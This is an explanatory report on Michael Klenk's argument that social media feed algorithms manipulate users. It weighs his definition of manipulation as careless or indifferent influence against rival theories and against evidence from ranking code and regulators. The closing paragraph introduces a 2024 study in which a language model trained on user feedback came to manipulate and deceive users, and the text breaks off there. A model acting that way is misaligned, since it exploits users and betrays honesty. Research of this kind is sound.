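# Michael Klenk on Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online

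## The chapter, its question and the software it is about

Digital well-being is the extent to which technology helps or hinders people in living lives that are good for them. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and health researchers study it, and social media is a major topic. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that some social media software manipulates its users, and that this is bad for their well-being. His main example is the feed algorithm, which he calls a "newsfeed curator". This program selects and orders what a user sees on a service such as Facebook. This report quotes the chapter from Klenk's manuscript on PhilArchive, an open archive for philosophy.

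Klenk was at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands when the chapter came out. According to his profile at the University of Technology Nuremberg, he has been professor of practical philosophy there since 2026. The chapter is the fourth of thirteen in *Ethics of Digital Well-Being*, a collection that Christopher Burr and Luciano Floridi edited and Springer published in August 2020. In their introduction, *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being*, the editors deliberately use "digital well-being" loosely, for the study of how digital technologies affect our well-being and our idea of a good life. They leave open whether anyone needs a concept of digital well-being distinct from well-being itself.

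### A question about relationships

Klenk thinks earlier ethical work on social media mostly studied how users treat each other, such as how often they deceive one another, and how software affects users, such as whether people who spend more time on social networks are worse off. He thinks this work largely neglected the kind of relationship that software has with its users.

An invented case may help show why this is a separate question. Two fitness apps each get a woman to walk an extra mile a day. One explains what the walking does for her blood pressure, and the other threatens her with the loss of a 90-day streak. A researcher who counts only miles will find no difference between the apps, but most people would say they treat her differently.

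The gap was real but narrower than it may sound, because Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018) had already classified the ways in which software influences people. Their categories are coercion, which restricts a person's options, deception, which misleads her about what an option is worth, and persuasion, which covers everything else. Manipulation has no separate category. A TU Delft news item, *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI* (2024), connects Klenk's interest with the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target campaign messages. Manipulation was widely covered in the news at the time, but philosophers had hardly discussed it in connection with social media. Even two years after the chapter, Fleur Jongepier and Klenk, as editors of *The Philosophy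 of Online Manipulation* (2022), wrote in their *Introduction and overview of chapters* that the debate rested on "to some extent, underexplored territory".

Why should the kind of relationship matter for well-being, over and above its results? Klenk does not want his answer to depend on one contested view of what a good life is, so he runs through the four that philosophers most often defend:

- Hedonism: a person's life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain.
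- Desire theories: it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants or, in more careful versions, what she would want after informed deliberation.
- Objective-list theories: certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make her life better whatever attitude she takes to them.
- Life-satisfaction theories: it goes well to the extent that she is satisfied with her life as a whole.

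These theories of well-being can disagree about ordinary cases, such as that of someone who meant to go to bed and instead spent a pleasant hour watching videos. A hedonist counts the hour as a gain, at least until the person gets tired. A desire theorist has to decide whether the wish to watch or the wish to sleep counts. A defender of an objective list asks what friendship or knowledge the hour provided. On a life-satisfaction theory, one hour may hardly matter.

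Klenk claims that all four theories of well-being leave some room for the nature of an interaction to matter. On an objective-list theory it can matter directly, because relationships of mutual care and respect may themselves be on the list. Someone who persuades you with arguments and leaves you to draw your own conclusion shows you respect, which is good for you in itself. On hedonism, desire theories and life-satisfaction theories, the nature of an interaction can matter only through its effects. Klenk gives the example of paternalism, where someone whose decisions are made for her may enjoy the results for a while but gradually lose the ability to decide well. This seems plausible only as a claim about how people develop, so on these theories the argument must rest on facts about long-run effects, not on an analysis of the word "manipulation".

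### What an intelligent software agent is

Klenk takes his account of the software from Burr and colleagues. They define an intelligent software agent as a program that chooses actions towards a user, observes the response and adjusts its next choice to reach a set goal. "Agent" is a technical word here and does not imply a mind. Their examples include video recommenders, fitness trackers, video games and the systems that place advertisements on web pages. Each of these programs succeeds only if a person does something, such as clicking, buying or exercising.

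The interaction runs in a cycle of three steps:

1. The agent picks one of the actions open to it. It recommends a video, say, or displays a set of products and prices, and it may also settle the layout, order and timing.
2. The user responds. Her response gives the agent information about what she knows and prefers, and it also determines how well the agent's choice scored.
3. The agent updates its estimates in the light of the response, and the cycle starts again.

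Burr and colleagues describe the first step with standard decision theory. The designer gives the agent an objective, the quantity that it is to maximise (they and Klenk write "utility function"). For each available action *a* in the present situation *s*, the agent estimates the probability P of every possible outcome *s′*, multiplies it by the value U that the objective assigns to that outcome, and adds up the results:

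EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

The program then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the objective gives 1 for a click and 0 for anything else. The expected value of showing a post is then the estimated probability of a click, so the program chooses a post with an 8 per cent chance over one with a 5 per cent chance. The calculation does not include the user's reason for clicking. Real systems rarely work through every outcome, and most learn shortcuts that predict the score directly. But the designer still fixes the objective, and the program learns how to reach it.

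The user has her own goals, which may not fit the agent's objective. Burr and colleagues point out that engineers often treat "maximising relevance for the user" and "maximising clicks" as the same thing, although they can differ.

### One recommendation, step by step

The social network X has published much of its recommendation code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts she follows, and the system finds the rest through models of users' interests and interactions. Filters remove posts that are too old, that she has already seen or that carry a safety flag. Machine-learning models then predict how she will engage with each candidate, where engagement means measurable use such as clicks, viewing time and comments. Finally, the system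 combines the ranked posts with advertisements and other modules. The resulting ordered screen is the agent's action in the first step of the cycle.

The weight given to each predicted response strongly affects the ranking. Bekavac and Mayer cite figures from X's 2023 release, under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If we ignore all other engagement, a post with a 2 per cent chance of drawing a reply (0.02 × 27 = 0.54) would outrank a post with a 50 per cent chance of drawing a like (0.5 × 1 = 0.5). These figures are old, and the 2025 release leaves out much of what determines the ranking. The trade site PPC Land reported that X published newer code in January 2026.

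The second step comes when she replies to the post at the top, say an angry argument about bus fares. In the third, her reply joins millions of other responses in the data from which the system learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes the same loop as a general feature of recommender systems, in which the output shapes what users do and their actions become training data for the next version.

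Instagram works in a similar way. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, the system gathers public posts, processes signals about them and ranks them by a set of predictions. Several are about engagement, such as how long the user will keep watching short videos after opening one, or how likely she is to click to comment. Two others cover how informative a language model rates the post and how likely the user is to press "Interested" if the app asks her. So a real feed algorithm can have more varied targets than the one in the simple model, which counts clicks.

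The weakest point of the model is the idea that a response reveals the user's preferences. Burr and colleagues have doubts about this themselves, because they suspect that an agent that learns from clicks sometimes learns only what a person cannot resist. They describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers trained a program on the most-clicked stories of six news outlets, including the BBC, and then used it to score 33 outlets by their appeal. Judged by the clicks of the BBC's own audience, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* were all more appealing than the BBC, although these people had gone to the BBC. *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes the point in philosophical terms, saying that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires (what people want to want). The cycle can still work, since the agent needs only to predict the next response, not to understand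 it, but we cannot easily infer from a click that the user got what she wanted.

### Two grounds for suspicion

Klenk begins his case with a remark by Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said the people who built such applications set out to take up as much of users' time and attention as they could. Parker described this as "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk then gives two further reasons to suspect manipulation.

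These agents can infer a good deal about a user's beliefs, desires and personality from what she does online, even if she never enters her name or address. They can also use this knowledge to steer her. The best figures on this come from studies of 3.5 million people by Matz and colleagues (2017), which Burr and colleagues report. Advertisements that matched a person's level of extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than advertisements that did not. Burr and colleagues add that most companies did not yet tailor their messages so finely.

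Klenk grants that the evidence is "still indeterminate as to the classification of the influence at hand", even though people often picture manipulators as controlling others. He seems right. A good teacher also knows her pupils well and changes what they do, and so does a doctor who talks a patient out of smoking. Manipulators and honest persuaders both have knowledge and influence, so more data on how well software predicts or steers people would not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires an account of what manipulation is.

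### The argument in outline

Klenk's account, in one line, is that to manipulate someone is to try to get her to do something by a means chosen without regard to whether it reveals her reasons for doing it. A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of doing, believing or feeling something, whether or not the person has noticed it. Klenk's word for the disregard is "carelessness", and he calls an influence "directed" if it aims at some particular behaviour. With these terms the argument is short:

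Premise 1: If intelligent software agents attempt directed and careless influence on human users, they manipulate those users.

Premise 2: Some intelligent software agents attempt directed and careless influence on human users.

Conclusion: Some intelligent software agents manipulate human users.

The argument is valid only if the first premise applies to each agent individually, so that any program that attempts this sort of influence manipulates. Klenk clearly means it that way.

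The word "some" keeps the conclusion modest. A single manipulative program would make it true, and it doesn't establish what share of recommender systems manipulate, or how often. Klenk is less careful at the end of the chapter, where he writes that "current software-to-human interactions" are not conducive to digital well-being. That much broader claim would need evidence about how common manipulative programs are. The conclusion also doesn't mention well-being. Klenk links manipulation to harm in a further step, arguing that it undermines autonomy because a manipulated person has less opportunity to assess her own reasons and act on them.

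Most of the chapter's evidence about software supports the second premise. The first premise follows directly from the definition of manipulation, so it is only as good as that definition, which has to work for ordinary dealings between people before anyone applies it to a feed.

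## What counts as manipulation, judged by cases

Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation against brief stories about people influencing each other. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk 2022) calls this the method of cases. A definition fails if it leaves out something that clearly is manipulation or lets in something that clearly isn't. Klenk's chapter relies on this method, so it seems fair to judge his definition by it.

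### The definition of 2020

Klenk defines manipulative action in terms of a manipulator M, a target S, a behaviour *b* and a method *m*. M aims to manipulate S only if:

(a) M aims to get S to do *b* by means of *m*, and

(b) M disregards whether *m* reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing *b*.

"Method" is very broad here, and covers arguments, gestures, smells and even ignoring someone's call to provoke her. Condition (a) requires the influence to be directed, which rules out accidental influence. A very tall man who intimidates people without meaning to, for example, does not manipulate them. For Klenk, an attempt is enough even if M fails, so a manipulator can be very unskilled.

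Condition (b) uses the odd English phrase "eventually existing reasons". Klenk explains that such reasons might or might not exist, which is roughly what the German word *eventuell* conveys. M can therefore manipulate S into doing something that S has every reason to do. Whether M manipulates S depends on why M chose the method. On this account, the typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had not revealed S's reasons. He may still care about the reasons themselves. For example, a father may know that his daughter needs sleep but not care whether his way of getting her to bed helps her see that.

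A persuader wants the other person to act and to see that the request is reasonable. She need not succeed, and she need not present the evidence herself. Klenk's example is telling someone to stop smoking because all the experts agree that it causes cancer. This is not manipulation, because the speaker intends to convey a reason, even though she relies on the experts' word.

Klenk compares his account of manipulation with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Frankfurt's liar wants people to believe something false, whereas his bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Klenk's manipulator is indifferent to reasons rather than truth, and he can use any method of influence, not just speech. So someone can manipulate people without wanting them to reason badly, as long as he does not care whether they reason well.

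### Four cases, and a problem with the chocolate

The chapter applies the definition to four everyday cases. An advertising manager commissions video clips that present a detergent as better than its rivals, and she does not care that there is no evidence for this. A school board rearranges a cafeteria so that pupils eat more healthily. A mother promises little Daniel chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. In the last case, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell will make visitors more inclined to buy.

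Klenk classifies all four cases as manipulation. The detergent's buyers probably have no good reason to prefer it, while the pupils and Daniel probably have reasons to do what the adults want. But the influencer never chooses the method in order to show anyone such reasons. The cookies also show that manipulation doesn't require words, and so doesn't require false statements.

Daniel is the difficult case. His mother openly promises him chocolate for going to bed, which gives him a new reason to go, and her plan works only if he understands it. But the promise does not reveal the reasons he already had, such as how tired he will be tomorrow. The chocolate seems both to create a reason and to reveal it, and the definition does not settle whether reasons of this kind count.

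If reasons created by the method itself count, then Daniel's mother deliberately reveals a reason and is not manipulating him. But much emotional pressure would not be manipulation either, because, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, pressure often creates a good practical reason to give in. That would be awkward for Klenk, who wants pressure to count as manipulation. If only reasons that exist independently of the method count, then using the chocolate is manipulative, as Klenk thinks, but so is offering someone a wage.

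A footnote on trading adds to the problem. Burr and colleagues divide persuasion into trading, which benefits both sides, and nudging, which steers people without removing options. Klenk remarks that nudging is more manipulative than trading, because a trader has to represent the other person's reasons. (The manuscript prints "nudging" on both sides of the comparison, an obvious slip.) Yet the mother's offer is a trade, chocolate for a quiet evening. Perhaps trading is just a milder kind of manipulation, but in *(Online) Manipulation*, which appeared online in 2021, Klenk writes that an action either is or isn't manipulative.

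The same uncertainty affects coercion. In the 2021 paper, Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. A year later, Jongepier and Klenk say that one advantage of this kind of account is that it distinguishes the two. They argue that a coercer, unlike a manipulator, cares about reasons, since a robber relies on his victim to see that she has a good reason to hand over the money. Daniel's mother relies on him in the same way. The simplest fix would be to drop the verdict on Daniel, but Klenk would then have to explain why open pressure is different.

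### Three rival definitions

**Hidden influence.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk (2023) notes in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that they treat hiddenness as its only necessary condition. Their view fits the popular picture of the manipulator as a puppeteer, and it clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open.

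The main counterexample is another of Barnhill's cases. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Mike need not hide any of this, and Janice may understand exactly what he is doing. Klenk adds an online version, in which a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

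Klenk also has an argument that does not depend on such cases. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and she sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, he has not manipulated her. Klenk thinks this requirement wrongly makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should regulate the manipulators. This argument seems weaker than the one from Mike's guilt trip. Susser and his colleagues can say that the salesman tried to manipulate her and failed, and we can blame people for attempts. They cannot say that about Mike, who succeeded in the open. They could call his behaviour coercion, but he took away none of Janice's options.

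**Bypassing rationality.** The legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A related idea is that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes this as the dominant view, if there is one. It fits the cases of the cookies and the cafeteria well.

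In Moti Gorin's counterexample, a politician finds that her voters are rational and care about the environment. She wins the election by giving them good arguments for protecting it, although she does not care about it herself. Jongepier and Klenk take this to be manipulation that works through people's reason. In his blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk explains that she cares only about which tactic is effective. The view that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason also seems to count too many cases as manipulation. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk points out that we often accept what a credible person tells us without conscious deliberation, and that this hardly makes the speaker a manipulator.

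The politician may not be a convincing example of manipulation. Many readers may call her insincere but not manipulative, since her voters heard good arguments for a true conclusion. It is also not obvious that she meets condition (b). She pays close attention to whether her arguments reveal reasons, because that wins votes. She disregards it only in the sense that she would drop the arguments as soon as something else worked better. If that counts as disregard, a barrister who argues well because she wants to win is also a manipulator.

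One account treats manipulation as trickery, or inducing a mistake. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the manipulator's own ideals for such states. Shakespeare's Iago fits this account well, because he wants Othello to believe a falsehood and to be jealous without cause. Nagging and peer pressure fit less well, since they need not involve any trick.

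In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle revises his theory and defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, according to the March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or an akratic choice, made against one's better judgement. A father who gives in to his son's nagging for a new phone, while still thinking that he shouldn't, makes an akratic mistake. The encyclopedia leaves open whether manipulative pressure always works this way.

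Klenk's main objection is that manipulators often have no wish to cause a mistake. He describes someone who runs an automated test of several web page designs and lets the software adopt whichever sells most. The winning design may contain a deceptive trick that the page's owner never thought about, since the owner wanted sales and did not care how he got them. The detergent manager may be similar, if she neither knows nor cares whether her product is better. Klenk's account has its clearest advantage over Noggle's, which requires an intention to trick, in these cases, because they are common and hard to describe as attempts to mislead.

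The table sets out the verdicts that seem to follow from each definition. Several of them depend on details that the stories leave open.

| Case | Careless influence (Klenk) | Hidden influence | Bypassing rationality | Trickery or induced mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent advertisement | Yes | Only if viewers cannot easily see how it works on them | Probably | Only if the manager wants to mislead |
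| School cafeteria | Yes | Yes, if pupils don't notice | Yes | No, if the board thinks healthy food is the right choice |
| Daniel's chocolate | Yes, if only prior reasons count | No | Probably not | No |
| Cookies at the viewing | Yes | Yes, unless buyers see through it | Yes | Yes, if the seller thinks the smell a bad reason to buy |
| Mike's guilt trip | Yes, according to Klenk | No | Probably | Not by Mike's own standard, unless Janice acts against her better judgement |
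| Gorin's politician | Yes, if she would switch tactics | Only if her motive counts as part of the influence | No | No |

Mike's entry in the last column may look surprising, but in Barnhill's story he thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by his own standards he is not inducing a faulty emotion. He is also an awkward case for Klenk, because he tells Janice about her parents' fear, which is arguably a reason for her to stay at home. On Klenk's account, Mike is careless only if he would have said the same thing whether or not it gave her a reason.

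### "Only if" and "if and only if"

Klenk's 2020 definition has a logical gap. Because it uses "only if", we can conclude that someone who doesn't meet both conditions is not a manipulator, but not that someone who meets both is one. Similarly, a figure is a square only if it has four sides, but not every four-sided figure is a square. Klenk nevertheless calls an agent manipulative whenever it meets both conditions, and the first premise of his argument about software depends on that inference.

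The 2021 paper closes the gap by writing "if and only if", and extends the definition from behaviour to whatever the manipulator wants the target to do, think or feel. In his conclusion, however, Klenk leaves a full list of necessary and sufficient conditions to future work.

A case of manipulation in which the influencer is careless supports the claim that carelessness is necessary. The stronger claim, that carelessness and directed influence are together sufficient, has to be tested against harmless influence, which the definition should exclude. But the chapter's four main cases are all meant to be manipulation, and Klenk offers few examples of harmless influence beyond arguments and honest appeals to experts, which any sensible definition would exclude.

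The necessary condition has its own problem, because it mentions only reasons for doing *b*. A man might sincerely want a friend to see every advantage of joining his sailing club, but deliberately not mention the fees. He chose his method to reveal reasons, so on Klenk's definition he is not manipulating her, though many people would say he is. Klenk could revise the condition to cover reasons against doing *b* as well, and he accepts that he has yet to specify the ideal to which manipulators are indifferent.

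### Does the definition let in too much?

Counterexamples are easy to find among cases of harmless influence. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview wants the interviewers to think well of him, and he would probably wear it whether or not it indicated anything about his suitability, so he seems to meet both conditions. The example is particularly awkward for Klenk because he uses it himself, following Noggle, to argue against the idea that all influence between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. He writes that dressing up for an interview does not look like manipulation.

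Klenk anticipates the objection that his account counts too many actions as manipulative. He accepts that it covers very many economic interactions, because sellers do not usually aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them, but he replies that manipulation need not be wrong. If we stop treating the word as an accusation, it is not absurd to apply it to shopkeepers, or to parents at bedtime. Klenk had been a little stricter in a footnote to the chapter, where he denied that his account covers unreasonably many actions and found "a slight blemish" in those it does cover.

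The reply is consistent, but it has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the same move on behalf of the bypassing view and objects that it would "merely move the problem", since we would now want to know which manipulation is wrong and why. It also observes that people who call an influence manipulation usually mean to criticise it. In 2024 Klenk also describes manipulation as morally dubious, and he criticises a rival definition because it may be too wide. He admits that his own definition, too, might make every generative AI system manipulative, which would not help anyone tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

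If manipulation includes interview suits and bedtime chocolate, the chapter's conclusion that feed algorithms manipulate their users is easier to establish, but also less informative and less alarming. The chapter then depends mostly on the separate argument that manipulation harms people.

### From "carelessness" to "indifference"

Klenk warned in 2020 that by "carelessness" he did not mean sloppiness. A person can be careless about his public image, making no effort to shape it, and still happen to have a good one. Jongepier and Klenk later used the term "negligence". In a 2024 blog post, Klenk wrote that "carelessness" still too often suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan with great care. He now calls the view "indifference", because a manipulator can be meticulous about getting results and indifferent only to revealing reasons.

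The wording of the condition changed too. In 2020, the manipulator "disregards" whether the method reveals reasons. In the 2024 article, manipulation is influence that aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons. Suppose a cafeteria manager sincerely hopes that her new display will teach pupils something about food, but chose the layout from sales figures alone. Her concern for the pupils' reasons does not explain her choice, so she manipulates on the later wording. On the earlier wording she arguably does not, because she does not disregard their reasons. The later wording is also easier to apply to things without intentions.

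### What judgements about cases can settle

Work from 2025 and 2026 challenges Klenk's definition mostly by offering alternatives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Massimo Renzo's account requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so mere indifference would not be enough. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that philosophy still lacks a wide theory of manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, Cohen argues in the same book that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever capture it. He thinks influences resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to a greater or lesser degree, and that the metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites them. If he is right, Klenk should not have put his definition in "if and only if" form.

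Klenk has some support from Yoldaş, whose *When Does Influence Become Manipulation?*, a conference abstract on computational propaganda, favors "intentional but careless influence" over accounts that require hidden motives or bypassed reasoning. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that experts often describe manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, which is closer to Susser and his colleagues' view than to Klenk's. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence.

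Cases can still refute a general claim. If Mike manipulates Janice openly, then manipulation is not always hidden. But this convinces only people who accept the verdict, and the verdicts most useful to Klenk, on the politician and on Daniel, are among the least secure. Klenk warns against resting an argument entirely on intuitions about examples. Jongepier and Klenk add that these intuitions may be shared only by philosophers from rich, educated Western societies.

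Surveys could help show what counts as manipulation. Klenk knows of only one group of studies in which researchers, Osman and Bechlivanidis, directly asked lay people what they count as manipulation. The answers sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions, and how serious people think manipulation is depends on the context. But survey answers alone could not overrule a definition. Klenk imagines an AI system that persuades its users that covert influence is a legitimate kind of persuasion, and he thinks their new opinion would not be a reason to revise our theory.

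Some vagueness about what counts as manipulation may be acceptable. Jongepier and Klenk adapt a remark by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell that geologists can study mountains even though nobody can say exactly where mountains begin. For an argument about software, the important question is whether feeds resemble the clear cases or the doubtful ones, and the answer depends on what their makers built them to do.

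## Whether feed algorithms manipulate, by documents and by reasoning

Klenk's second premise, that some software attempts directed and careless influence on its users, is about aims, so a study that only measures how users react can't settle it. Klenk therefore asks researchers to look at the "supply-side", meaning the software and the people who build it. In 2020 he knew of hardly any such work besides Burr and colleagues'. Otherwise he relied on Sean Parker's statement about Facebook and on the fact that companies such as Facebook and Google depend on advertising revenue.

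Neither is strong evidence about a feed algorithm. Parker was talking about likes and comments, which he said gave users "a little dopamine hit" and got them to post more. A service could have both and still show posts in date order. The business model is better evidence, because more viewing time leaves more room for advertisements. But a company that sells advertising also needs its users to come back next year, so it has some reason to care whether they are satisfied. Klenk later became more cautious about Parker, and in his 2024 blog post he calls the connection between what Parker or the company intended and the influence on an individual user "tenuous and probably opaque".

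### Company papers, regulators and code

Lawsuits in the United States have since made many internal documents public. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) reports that cases in two California courts, one federal and one state, were unearthing documents embarrassing to technology companies. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta aimed to get academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media use to declining mental health, and rebuffed its own staff's attempts to study the effects on teenagers. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reports that the plaintiffs allege that features like endless scrolling kept them hooked and harmed their mental health.

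Such papers can show how people inside a company thought about harm. They are less useful for Klenk's premise, since a company can be indifferent to teenagers' health without its feed being indifferent to revealing reasons to users, or the reverse. Lawyers also select the papers they file, and plaintiffs' lawyers look for damaging ones.

The European Commission has investigated several services under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's endless supply of new videos can push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok rejected this as "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook, covering infinite scroll,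 autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender systems (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", but the legal basis for this is contestable.

Most of this is about risks to users. "Autopilot mode", for example, describes a user's state of mind, which matters more to someone who thinks manipulation bypasses reason than to Klenk. A finding from November 2026, also preliminary, comes closer to his premise. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. If the description is right, the feed selects videos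 based on what the user watched, regardless of whether she has any reason to watch more of it.

Ranking code is the most direct evidence, because it contains at least part of the objective. X's published weights apply to users' predicted responses, such as replies and likes, so what a post shows a user affects its ranking only if it changes what she does. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson describe two similar systems in their chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's volume. On their account, YouTube ranked videos by clicks, watch time and fit with the viewer's interests. Facebook's advertising system weighed a user's likelihood of engaging against the advertiser's bid and the money Facebook would earn.

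But platforms also say they rank for satisfaction. According to Meta, Instagram's feed ranking uses predictions of whether a user would press "Interested" and of how informative a post is. This weakens the claim that feeds maximise engagement alone, but it weakens Klenk's argument less, because his definition of manipulation does not mention engagement. A feed that maximised satisfaction would still be careless if it showed people whatever left them content, regardless of whether they could see why it was worth their time.

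The informativeness rating is harder for Klenk to dismiss. People often have good reason to read a post if it is informative, so a feed that ranks such posts higher gives some weight to something close to a reason. Whether this counts for Klenk depends on why Meta included the rating. If Meta found that people stay longer when posts are informative, he could say the rating is just another way to keep them there.

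### Stated aims and actual ones

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, now follows five values, one of which is human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). None of the published feed objectives contains anything so explicit. A company that takes human agency seriously has a motive to help people see their own reasons. Still, the Model Spec is a statement of intent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a way to give people clearer expectations of how models "are intended to behave".

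Intended and actual aims can differ for ordinary reasons. Companies write public statements partly for regulators, customers and courts. The executive who states the aim rarely sets the algorithm's weights. Even an honest engineer has to replace the aim with something a computer can measure, such as viewing time instead of interest.

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by Pepp and her colleagues, gives an invented example of this last problem. An engineer at Instagram wants to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the program shows people extreme right-wing propaganda alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others are appalled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer never wanted this result, and a search through her emails would not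 reveal it.

### Does maximising clicks crowd out reasons?

Besides citing documents, Klenk argues that the aim of maximising engagement necessarily "crowds out the aim of revealing reasons". He supports this with the principle that nobody can intend two mutually exclusive things at once, such as leaving a room and remaining in it.

Suppose a feed can show a bus passenger one of two items. Item A has the headline "Passengers can't believe what happened next", and she has a 12 per cent chance of clicking on it. Item B has the headline "Your route stops running on Monday", which gives her a reason to read it, but she has an 8 per cent chance of clicking. The program scores a click as 1. The table gives the scores under four arrangements, two of which add a bonus for showing a reason.

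| Arrangement | Score of A | Score of B | Item shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 0.12 | 0.08 | A |
| Clicks only, with the percentages swapped | 0.08 | 0.12 | B |
| Clicks plus a bonus of 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | B |
| Clicks plus a bonus of 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 | A |

The arrangements that select headlines only by clicks support Klenk. When the percentages are swapped, the passenger gets the useful headline, but only because it draws more clicks. The choice would change back if the percentages did.

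The bonus of 0.10 shows that crowding out is not necessary for software in general. This program favours items likely to be clicked but also gives weight to reasons, which here determine its choice. Klenk's principle about intentions doesn't rule this out, because clicking and seeing a reason are compatible, unlike leaving and staying. Even a program that strictly maximises clicks could use reasons to break ties. If two items each had a 12 per cent chance of being clicked, it could always show the one with the informative headline without reducing expected clicks.

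Klenk's reasoning supports a narrower claim, that if a feed's objective contains only clicks, nothing else influences what the feed selects. That claim is true almost by definition. Whether a particular feed has such an objective is a factual question, so his argument still depends on the documents.

The bonus of 0.03 raises a difficulty that Klenk does not discuss, because the program gives reasons some weight but still shows A. On his 2020 wording, the program probably isn't manipulating anyone, since it doesn't disregard whether the headline reveals a reason. On his 2024 wording it is, because the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain why the passenger sees A. Real feeds combine many predictions, so such cases may be common, and Klenk would need to say how much weight a feed must give reasons to avoid being manipulative.

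In his article on generative AI, Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system showed with what it would have shown if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy is a sign of manipulation. The test works for the original figures, where the program shows A and an honest adviser would have shown B. It fails in the swapped case, where both would show B although the program is just as indifferent. An investigator would therefore have to compare many choices, including some in which the useful item is less popular.

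### Reasons as a means

Some software does give its users reasons. Klenk discusses Cronometer, a nutrition app that emails customers to tell them, for example, that most people who log at least one activity in their first week go on using the app. He accepts that this is a reason and that the company may well reveal it on purpose. But giving reasons may just happen to be the most reliable way to get people to act. In that case, he says, the company's intention is really to choose whatever makes the desired action most likely.

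Christopher Burr raised a similar objection to a draft of the chapter. Software might reveal reasons because this helps establish trust, so pursuing engagement could be compatible with revealing reasons. Klenk grants the point but replies that software agents are unlikely to aim at revealing reasons "as a final end", or for its own sake, so he concludes that they still act manipulatively.

This reply adds a condition that is not in the definition, since a program that checks for reasons because they build trust does not disregard them. If Klenk requires that giving reasons be a final end, he also has to condemn a doctor who explains a treatment carefully because patients who understand it are more likely to take their pills. Gorin's example of the politician raised the same problem. It seems better to say that using reasons as a means is risky, because a program designed to build trust only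 for the engagement it brings will stop giving reasons once something else produces more engagement.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how that can happen. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their test situations. They had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, and collected the equivalent of thumbs up and thumbs down. Then they trained the model on this feedback and repeated the procedure several times. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts and covered therapy-like talks, help with bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

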